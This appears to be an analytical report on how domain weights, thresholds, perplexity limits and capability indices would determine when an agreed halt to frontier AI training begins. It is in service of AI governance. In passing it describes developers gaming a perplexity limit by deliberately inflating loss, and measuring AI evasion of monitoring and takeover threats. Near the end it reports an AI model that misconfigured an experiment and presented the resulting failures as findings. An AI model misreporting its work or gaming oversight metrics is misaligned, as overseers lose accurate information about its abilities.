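| Teaching and service | 16.7% | 25% | 0% |

The figures are imaginary, but they keep the real contrast between small, risky technical fields and the large payroll of office work.

Three hypothetical AI systems have passed different sets of domains. The laboratory system has passed AI research and software, cybersecurity and life science. The strategist has passed the same domains plus persuasion and strategy. The office system has passed only the domains of office and professional work and of teaching and service. The halt begins when a system's score is more than half.

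| System | Equal score | Wage score | Risk score | Weightings that halt training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 50% | 15% | 80% | Risk |
| Office | 33% | 70% | 5% | Wage |
| Strategist | 67% | 30% | 95% | Equal and risk |

Wage and risk weights give opposite results for every system. The laboratory system scores exactly 50% under equal weights, so its developer would have to stop training if the line is "at least half" but could continue if it is "more than half".

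Six domains allow 64 combinations of passes and failures. With the line at more than half the total weight, the three weightings agree on 37 of these and split on 27. They split only when a system has passed two, three or four domains, and they split on 16 of the 20 combinations with exactly three passes. The choice of weights therefore matters most when a system has passed about half the domains, which is where a threshold of "most domains" is supposed to determine whether the line is crossed.

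### How far apart two scores can be

The parties can work out the largest possible disagreement before they test any system, because it depends only on the weights. If one side gives domain i the weight aᵢ and the other gives it bᵢ, then

gap between the two scores ≤ ½ × (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|)

The scores from two weightings differ by at most half the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. The gap between the scores is the sum of aᵢ − bᵢ over the domains AI has passed, so it is largest when AI has passed exactly the domains that one weighting weights more heavily than the other. Both sets of weights add up to 100%, so that weighting's excess in those domains equals its shortfall in the rest, and each is half the sum of the absolute differences.

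The wage and risk weights differ by 20, 23, 22, 0, 40 and 25 points in the six domains. These differences add up to 130, so a system's scores under the two weightings can differ by at most half that, or 65 points. The limit is about 37 points for equal and wage weights and 30 for equal and risk weights. The systems above reach all three limits. For example, the strategist scores 67% under equal weights and 30% under wage weights.

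If two delegations' weights can produce scores at most 4 points apart, the choice between them can change the result only when a system scores within 4 points of the line, so they may not need to argue about it. If equal and risk weights can differ by up to 30 points and the line is at 50%, an equal-weight score above 80% guarantees that the risk score is also over the line, and one below 20% guarantees that it is not. Wage and risk weights can differ by up to 65 points, which is more than the distance from the line to either end of the scale, so no score under one guarantees the result under the other.

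A more detailed list of domains usually makes wage and risk weights diverge further. In the example, persuasion and strategy has 15% of both wages and risk. Suppose the parties split it into advertising and sales, with 13% of wages and 3% of risk, and political and military strategy, with 2% of wages and 12% of risk. The bound then rises from 65 to 75 points. Splitting a domain can never lower the bound, because it can only reveal differences that had cancelled out within the broader domain.

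The Remote Labor Index, the test built from past freelance projects, is a real example because it scores the same results both by the number of projects and by their price. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports an average price of $632.60 and a median of $200. The cheaper half of the 240 projects is therefore worth at most $24,000, or 17% of the $143,991 total. An AI that completed exactly that half would score 50% by number and at most 17% by price, a gap of at least 33 points.

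The actual gap for the best system in 2025 was little more than one point, because both scores were close to zero. The gap could widen as scores rise, unless AI does equally well on cheap and expensive projects, and some evidence suggests it might. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety found that newer models' success rates did not fall as projects took people longer, and longer projects usually cost more. The models still could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they could finish in minutes some coding work that would take a person hours.

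The gap between two scores depends on whether the domains AI has passed are the ones weighted differently. If AI's strengths were unrelated to wages or danger, the three scores would usually be close. When its strengths are concentrated in technical work, as in the laboratory system, the gap is close to the maximum.

Better AI does not necessarily narrow the gap. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares an AI system's knowledge to a bridge on pylons, with the tasks it handles badly in the long spans between them. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, their average length is 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Both averages halve, but the weighted one is still 36% higher. In this model, an AI can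 improve everywhere and remain just as uneven. The model is deliberately simple, and it compares equal counting with weighting by use, not by wages or risk.

### How the height of the line changes the verdict

Nobody knows in which order AI will pass the six domains. The table shows how many it must pass before the halt begins in two extreme cases, one going down the list from AI research and the other going up the list from teaching.

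| Order of passing | Line | Equal weights | Wage weights | Risk weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research first, teaching last | More than 50% | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI research first, teaching last | More than 95% | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Teaching first, AI research last | More than 50% | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Teaching first, AI research last | More than 95% | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When the threshold is set at more than 50%, the choice of weights can move the halt by three domains, which might mean several years, and the weightings disagree on 27 of the 64 possible combinations. When it is set at more than 95%, the choice of weights moves the halt by at most one domain, and the weightings disagree on only 3 combinations.

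A high line therefore removes most of the disagreement, but mainly by delaying the crossing under every weighting. The laboratory system scores 80% under risk weights, well over half but well short of 95%, so it would not cross the higher line under any weighting.

Some of the remaining disagreements are serious. An AI that had passed everything except cybersecurity and life science would score 95% by wages but only 50% by risk. If the treaty required "at least 95%", wage weighting would trigger a halt even though the AI couldn't match people in either domain. If it required "more than 95%", an AI could fail either domain and still trigger the halt, but not both. The two domains barely affect the wage-weighted score because together they make up only 5% of it.

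Risk weights have the same weakness at the other end of the list. The strategist scores 95% under them without passing office work or teaching, so a delegation that cared about jobs could fairly object that 95% did not mean "essentially all". Under equal weights, a system must pass every domain on so short a list to cross the line.

If no weighting gives any domain a weight of zero, all the weightings agree when the line is at 100%, because an AI must pass every domain to reach it. They also agree when the line is just above zero, because passing any one domain is enough. These two cases amount to the all-of and any-of rules, so the parties would no longer need weights. In the example, risk weighting gives teaching and service no weight, so an AI could score 100% by risk without passing that domain.

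### Small changes in the weights

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) proves in general that a claim of generality depends on the weights. In this framework, a system is AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a measure of performance, a budget of resources such as computing power, and a task distribution, which is the probability of drawing each task in a random test. When every task is either passed or failed, the system's chance of passing a randomly drawn task is its weighted score, with the probabilities as weights.

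The basic result can be proved with any system that does well at one task and badly at another. The system counts as general if the distribution puts all its probability on the first task, but not if it puts all of it on the second. These distributions are unrealistically narrow, so the proof shows only that verdicts can depend on the distribution, not how often they would under weights that someone might propose. The six-domain example suggests that verdicts could often depend on the choice of such weights.

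A second theorem concerns smaller changes. Majumdar's definition of AGI includes a breadth condition, which requires the system to succeed on a random task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed share of failures. If the system fails at any task, giving that task enough extra probability will break the condition. Total variation distance measures the size of the change. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same group of tasks. For a list of domains, this is the same quantity as the bound above.

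Majumdar writes that "arbitrarily small" changes can undo a claim of generality, which is too strong. The proof moves a share of the probability larger than δ, so if the definition allows 5% failures, the proof has to move more than 5 points. A system already close to the limit could fail after a smaller change. The bound gives the exact margin, because changing the weights can't move a score by more than the distance between the old and new weights. A system that scores 60% against a 50% line stays over it after any change of less than 10 points, while a system that scores 96% against a 95% line has a margin of only one point.

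Ordinary economic change could reverse a result that close. Suppose the rule is "at least 95%" by wages and the AI has passed everything except cybersecurity and life science. If companies hired more security staff and cybersecurity rose from 2% to 3% of wages, the AI's score would fall to 94% and the halt would end, although the AI had not changed. The parties could prevent this by fixing the weights to a base year, but the choice of year would still matter.

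Majumdar also considers allowing every possible weighting. A system's lowest possible score is then its score on its weakest task, so to count as general under every weighting, it has to do well at every task on the list. Majumdar concludes that predictions of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" unless they specify the tasks and their distribution. That is a fair criticism of many speeches and forecasts, but less of a problem for a treaty, which can specify its tasks and weights. Still, no party to the treaty can defend its weights by saying that they measure generality itself.

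### Compensation between domains

Even when the weights are agreed, strength in one domain can hide weakness in another, a problem called compensation. Reynolds separates two questions that a total score combines. The first is whether the scores are on a common scale, so that five points mean the same in law as in mathematics. The second is whether a gain in one domain should be allowed to offset a failure in another, which depends on what the score is for.

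In Reynolds's hypothetical example, a law firm tests an AI assistant on two kinds of employment request. After lawyers review the memos, 1 of 200 about termination clauses has a serious defect, compared with 18 of 200 about reasonable notice. The firm accepts a defect rate of up to 3%. If requests about termination clauses were nine times as common as the others, the overall rate would be about 1.4%, and the assistant would look safe for both. The firm therefore judges each kind of request separately. It also refuses to trade off some errors at all, such as a final memo that cites a case nobody can find.

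Researchers can reduce how much high scores make up for low ones by using the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean is the sum of n scores divided by n, while the geometric mean is the nth root of their product. For scores of 90% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 50% and the geometric mean is 30%. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero too.

Fourati applied a whole family of averages to the ten-domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-4 and GPT-5. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

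average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls further, the weakest domain counts for more. Fourati prefers the average of the results for p between −1 and 1.

| Type of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
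| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

The 58% for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total Hendrycks and colleagues now publish. GPT-5's scores fall steeply because it got zero for long-term memory storage.

Strictly, its geometric mean should also be zero. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive floor, and the result of 16% corresponds to a floor of one millionth of full marks. A floor of 1% would have given about 39%. Testing the system can't show which floor is right, yet the choice changes the result by 23 points.

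Fourati also simulated a future model that matched GPT-5 except for a memory-storage score of 30%. The arithmetic mean rises by 3 points, to 61%, but the geometric mean jumps from 16% to about 55%. A modest improvement in one domain would therefore trigger a halt set at a geometric mean of 50%. That may be reasonable if memory is what holds the system back.

As evidence for this stricter measure, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10% on it. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to the 6% it scored on a hard reasoning test. This is weak support, since other tests would have given different percentages.

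A geometric mean also depends on the weights. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning, which combines five smaller abilities, is 70% as an arithmetic mean. Fourati's geometric version is 19% with the weights that Hendrycks and colleagues chose and about 5% with equal weights. In the six-domain example, suppose the laboratory system earns partial credit, scoring 90% in each of its three strong domains and 10% in each of the others. Its geometric mean is 30% if the domains count equally, and higher if the strong domains carry more than half the weight.

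| Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 30% |
| Wage | 22% | 14% |
| Risk | 74% | 58% |

Every score falls, but with a threshold of more than half, training still halts under risk weighting and not under the other two. The geometric mean has little use when each domain is scored only as a pass or a fail, because it is 100% if AI has passed every domain with a positive weight and zero otherwise.

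Fourati intends the stricter average, the geometric mean, to stop people from crediting AI with general intelligence too early, and its lower scores do that. But if crossing the line triggers a halt, lower scores also make the rule more lenient. A geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same scores with the same weights, so at a given line it can delay a halt but never bring one forward. GPT-5 would have crossed a 50% line by the arithmetic mean but come nowhere near it by the geometric mean. The geometric mean keeps an AI's strengths from hiding its weaknesses, but an AI that could not form long-term memories would score zero even if it outperformed every human hacker.

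## Does a single capability score avoid the choice of weights?

Parties who can't agree on weights might prefer one number that rises with AI's abilities in general, because they would have no list of domains to argue about. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a number in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He argues that AI systems get most of their intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of text, so developers should compare systems by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text they have never seen.

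### Perplexity and the proposed limits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and repeats this for every token in the test text. If q₁ to q_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

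log-perplexity = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_N) ÷ N

Lower scores are better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score zero. OpenAI published log-perplexities for its own models, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, lists them beside the abilities that appeared at each level. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token.

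| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What OpenAI reports at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics begin to appear |
| 0.76 | 47% | Mathematical breakthroughs |

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise to stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on 30 November and called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit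 should be or who would check that companies kept to it.

Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI exceeds people, but no value of log-perplexity marks the point where AI matches a person. The lowest achievable value is also unknown, because some text is unpredictable however clever the reader is. The parties would have to choose a number by looking at what earlier systems could do when they reached it.

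There might be little time to choose. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would take nearly two years at the earlier rate and about three months at the recent one.

### How the test text sets the weights

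OpenAI measured these scores on a fixed sample of its own code. It keeps that code out of training, whereas questions from public tests often turn up in training data, as Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains. Using a private codebase is a sensible way to prevent memorisation, but it also determines which abilities count towards the scores.

Log-perplexity is an average over tokens, so each kind of text counts in proportion to its share of the tokens, and an ability counts to the extent that it helps the model predict those tokens. Suppose one ability multiplies the probability of the right token by 1.1 on 30% of the tokens, which lowers the score by 0.3 × ln 1.1, or about 0.029. Another ability doubles the probability on 1% of the tokens, which lowers the score by 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007. The first counts about four times as much, even if it is skill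 at formatting code and the second is skill at spotting security flaws. Knowledge of virology would hardly affect a score based on OpenAI's code, except through any skills it shares with programming.

Pachocki's case does not require the text to represent every domain. If one underlying ability helps a model predict all kinds of text, any large sample will measure it. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that a test on code could mislead because companies now train models on more code than before. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov checked whether the choice of text mattered by measuring the perplexity of 19 downloadable models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on web pages, code and a miscellaneous mix. The three sets of scores correlated strongly, and switching between them barely changed his results. Scores on single datasets agreed less closely.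 This matters here because OpenAI's code is a single source and, as OpenAI admits, a small sample.

Even if the choice of text makes little difference, the parties can't work out in advance which domains AI will have passed at a given score. Du (2024) found that as loss (another name for log-perplexity) falls, models can gain abilities that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from weaker models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

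Companies also divide text into tokens differently. If a model's total loss on a passage is 20, its average loss per token is 0.8 when the passage has 25 tokens and 1.0 when it has 20. A developer could move a score across a limit by changing how it divides the text. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would solve this, but companies also use different test texts. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves can be compared in shape but not in height. To set a common limit, the parties would have to choose one test text and keep it secret.

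### Similar loss, different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

The first is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for succeeding. The table shows four OpenAI models. The loss values come from *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese blog post on the exchange. Anthropic's index scores come from Kaplan's reply, and the last column from the public index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

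| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher on both Anthropic's and Epoch AI's capability indices. Anthropic computes its index largely from tests outsiders can't see, but Epoch AI's public index ranks the four models in the same order.

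In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Over the same period, Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 152.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the score worse on purpose. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks changes to training could raise a model's loss without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to every token with a Z in it, so its loss would be infinite. Much subtler changes would be enough. If a model gave a probability of 0.1% instead of 50% to 1% of the test tokens, its loss would rise by 0.01 × ln 500,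 or about 0.06, which is three quarters of the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites a point from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the wait to find better training methods, so progress might jump once the limit rose.

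Ivanov's estimates suggest how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among his 19 models, the score on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed log-perplexity, 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the pace. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply exactly, since companies would put more effort into other methods once pretraining was off limits.

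Pachocki had acknowledged much of this. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties from his essay, including that companies are hard to compare and that advances outside pretraining are neglected. His limits would also use "other measurements". Larsen and colleagues still prefer a perplexity limit to no limit, and think it is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: the overall capability of the finished system, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. These measures are closer to the dangers that worry Kaplan, but using several of them brings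 back the choice of weights that a single score was supposed to avoid. If a system crosses the threshold for capability but not the one for evading monitoring, the parties need a rule for combining the two results.

### The weights inside a capability index

A finished system's overall capability also needs a score, and the obvious candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks at once. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that the method places systems and benchmarks on one scale and doesn't need every system to have taken every test. In its standard form,

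expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−h(C − D)))

Here C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and h is how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. The statistician chooses the values of C, D and h that best fit all the known results. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 140. If h is 0.1, a system with a capability of 130 should score 27% and one at 150 should score 73%. If h is 0.3, they should score 5% and 95%.

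The fit produces weights even though nobody assigns them. If it minimises squared errors, each benchmark affects a system's capability score in proportion to h × p × (1 − p), where h is the benchmark's sharpness and p is the system's expected result on it. Sharper benchmarks therefore count for more. A benchmark on which the system scores 50% counts about five times as much as an equally sharp one on which it scores 95%.

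Old tests therefore lose their influence without anyone deciding that they should. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this happening to MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no system can legitimately score much above 93%. The index then depends on whichever harder tests people have built since.

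Researchers have written many hard tests of programming and mathematics and far fewer of persuasion or nursing. If ten programming tests and one biology test all separated strong systems from weak ones equally well, programming would get ten times the weight of biology. Adding tests to an index therefore has much the same effect as splitting one domain into several on an equally weighted list. A test on which strong systems do no better than weak ones gets an h near zero and hardly affects the score. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure what the tests have in common. But if the score is used to trigger a halt, a dangerous ability unrelated to general capability could grow without changing it.

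Anthropic built its own version of the index. According to the companion notes, *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. To use this version, rival companies would have to accept weights that depend on tests they have never seen.

Measurement error makes a threshold on the index less definite than it looks. Epoch AI's scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150. A halt might, for example, begin above 150. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, only Gemini 3 Pro's error range is entirely above that score, and seven other systems have ranges that include it.

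### Do abilities rise together?

The choice of weights matters less if AI systems that are better in one domain are better in all of them. Researchers test this with principal-component analysis, which finds the combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between systems, then the combination that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

In 2023 David Ilić applied a related method, factor analysis, to two public leaderboards, the larger covering 1,232 models. A single factor explained about 85% of the variation. But the models ranged from tiny to large, and training a larger model on more text tends to improve everything at once. In late 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed a more varied set of benchmarks and found that the first component explained only about half of the variation. The second component separated out systems that were good at working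 as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, a combination so typical of Anthropic's models that he called it "Claudiness". In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tried using the first component to predict AI agents' scores on particular tests, but relied on ratings by human judges for their final forecasts.

A simple model shows what these figures mean for weights. Suppose that a share ρ of the variation in every domain comes from a common factor, that the rest is independent, and that AI systems do equally well on average in every domain. If each domain's scores have a standard deviation of σ across systems, the typical gap between the scores under weights aᵢ and bᵢ is

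σ × √((1 − ρ) × ((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²))

The common factor cancels because both sets of weights add up to 100%. The table uses the wage and risk weights from the six-domain example, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Variation from the common factor | Correlation between wage and risk scores | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 12 points |
| 50% | 0.86 | 9 points |
| 85% | 0.97 | 5 points |

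These gaps are all far below the 65 points that the weights alone would allow. But even with a correlation of 0.97, disagreement is possible about any system within a few points of the threshold.

The assumption of equal averages is the weak part of the model, because correlation doesn't reflect constant differences in level. Suppose AI scores 80% in software and 40% in service work, and both scores rise by 10 points a year. The two scores are perfectly correlated. With 70% of the weight on software, the total is 68%, and with 30% it is 52%. If the line is at 60%, the halt begins 1.6 years earlier under the first weighting. Parties who see a strong common factor can expect different weightings to rank systems in much the same order, but not to give the same date for crossing the line.

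Evidence about 2026 systems is thinner and mixed. Ivanov found that perplexity and release date together explained 90% of the variation in index scores among the open models he studied. This supports a strong common factor among open models up to July 2026. But the level of a model's scores can still differ widely between benchmarks, as it does for GPT-5.5 on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

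## Which weighting tracks the danger a halt is meant to prevent?

A good trigger for a halt gives the parties time to act before the danger arrives and does not fire when there is no danger. These aims conflict, because a lower threshold gives more warning but more harmless systems cross it.

The amount of warning depends on the pace of progress:

warning time = distance from the line to the danger ÷ progress per year

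Suppose a danger lies 10 points above the line on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At 13.3 points a year, the pace Ivanov measured for the best open models, the parties would have nine months after a model crossed the line. If the pace doubled, they would have four and a half months, and inspectors who tested every six months might not notice the crossing until the danger had arrived.

A halt also stops only training, and people can keep using existing systems. If a developer finds that its new system can design a pathogen, cancelling the next training run does not make that system safe. The parties would also have to restrict access to it, so a halt triggered only once a system has a dangerous capability is already late.

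The table compares the weightings using the imaginary six-domain list from earlier. For each danger, it assumes a set of domains that AI must pass before the danger becomes real, and gives the score under each weighting of a system that has passed only those domains.

| Danger | Domains passed | Equal score | Wage score | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Life science | 17% | 3% | 25% |
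| Major cyberattack | Cybersecurity | 17% | 2% | 25% |
| AI research outruns human oversight | AI research and software | 17% | 10% | 30% |
| AI systems take power | AI research and software; cybersecurity; persuasion and strategy | 50% | 27% | 70% |
| People lose income and influence | Office and professional work; teaching and service | 33% | 70% | 5% |

If the threshold is "more than half", risk weighting triggers a halt only for the seizure of power, and wage weighting only for the loss of income. Equal weighting doesn't trigger a halt for any of the dangers, and no weighting triggers one for the pandemic, the cyberattack or the runaway research.

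Lowering the line to 20% solves most of the problem under risk weights, because every danger except the loss of income then starts a halt. Lowering it can't solve the problem under equal or wage weights. Under equal weights, the line must be below 16.7% for life science alone to start a halt, and then an AI that had passed only teaching and service would also stop all frontier training. Under wage weights, the line would have to be below 2% to cover cybersecurity. Every other domain weighs more than that, so passing any one domain would start a halt.

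### Misuse in biology and cyberattacks

A wage-weighted score registers these dangers late because so few people earn a living from the skills involved. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, in tests of models it had not yet released, had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These flaws were part of the mathematics from the start, so an attacker with a good enough AI system might find them too. The American wage survey has no separate entry for cryptographers, and an AI that surpassed all of them would barely change a wage-weighted score.

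A risk-based trigger could have fired in the summer. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. If a treaty had listed such attacks in an any-of rule, the halt would have begun four months before the December announcement. The companies are withholding the dates of the later discoveries, so the actual warning time may have been shorter.

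Would it have been a false alarm? The companies say the December weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, to which both plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. They also argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the argument is serious. A halt would not remove the weaknesses, but it could keep attackers from getting better tools while everyone else upgraded, if it covered every developer able to build those tools.

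Government agencies described the threat differently. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both statements may be true, since a weakness can matter a great deal for espionage while barely affecting ordinary shoppers. A treaty would need to specify which kind of threat counts.

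Hacking gives a clearer case. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework called for halting further development at that level until the company had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI chose to release the model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. A few days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 others had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. If they were right, an any-of rule tied to the critical threshold would have triggered a halt before most of the harm, but with little time to spare.

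Over the same months, AI did much less well on ordinary office work. In Hong's November results, none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its staff, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In one failure Hong and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A human colleague would have had to find and fix that mistake. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the October round.

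The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI tested public models while Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses with unreleased ones, which may also be better at office work. It still shows how far apart AI abilities can be. A halt triggered only when AI matched Epoch AI's staff would not have begun by November 2026, although AI had already found attacks that cryptographers had missed.

Equal weighting would have triggered a halt in 2025, when GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten-domain score, about a year before Astra reached OpenAI's critical threshold. The early halt would have guarded against hacking only by luck, because GPT-5 earned its points in areas such as reading, mathematics and general knowledge. A system with the same score and no hacking skill would also have triggered a halt to all training.

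In biology, every weighting would fire too late if passing meant matching professionals, since an AI that coaches beginners could be dangerous sooner.

### AI research that outruns human oversight

The fear is that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that people can no longer understand or check what they are building. Clark reproduces a statement warning of this, whose backers include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. According to the statement, society "may need the option to buy time", but no company or country wants to slow down alone.

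The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. The researchers held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they also looked at employee surveys.

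Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared how fast its scores had risen since October 2025 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
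| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one, moving at 1.9 times the old pace. The figure is lower when METR includes other companies' models, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

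METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. On the main estimate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

That is close to a threshold Anthropic has set for itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with the automation of research as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

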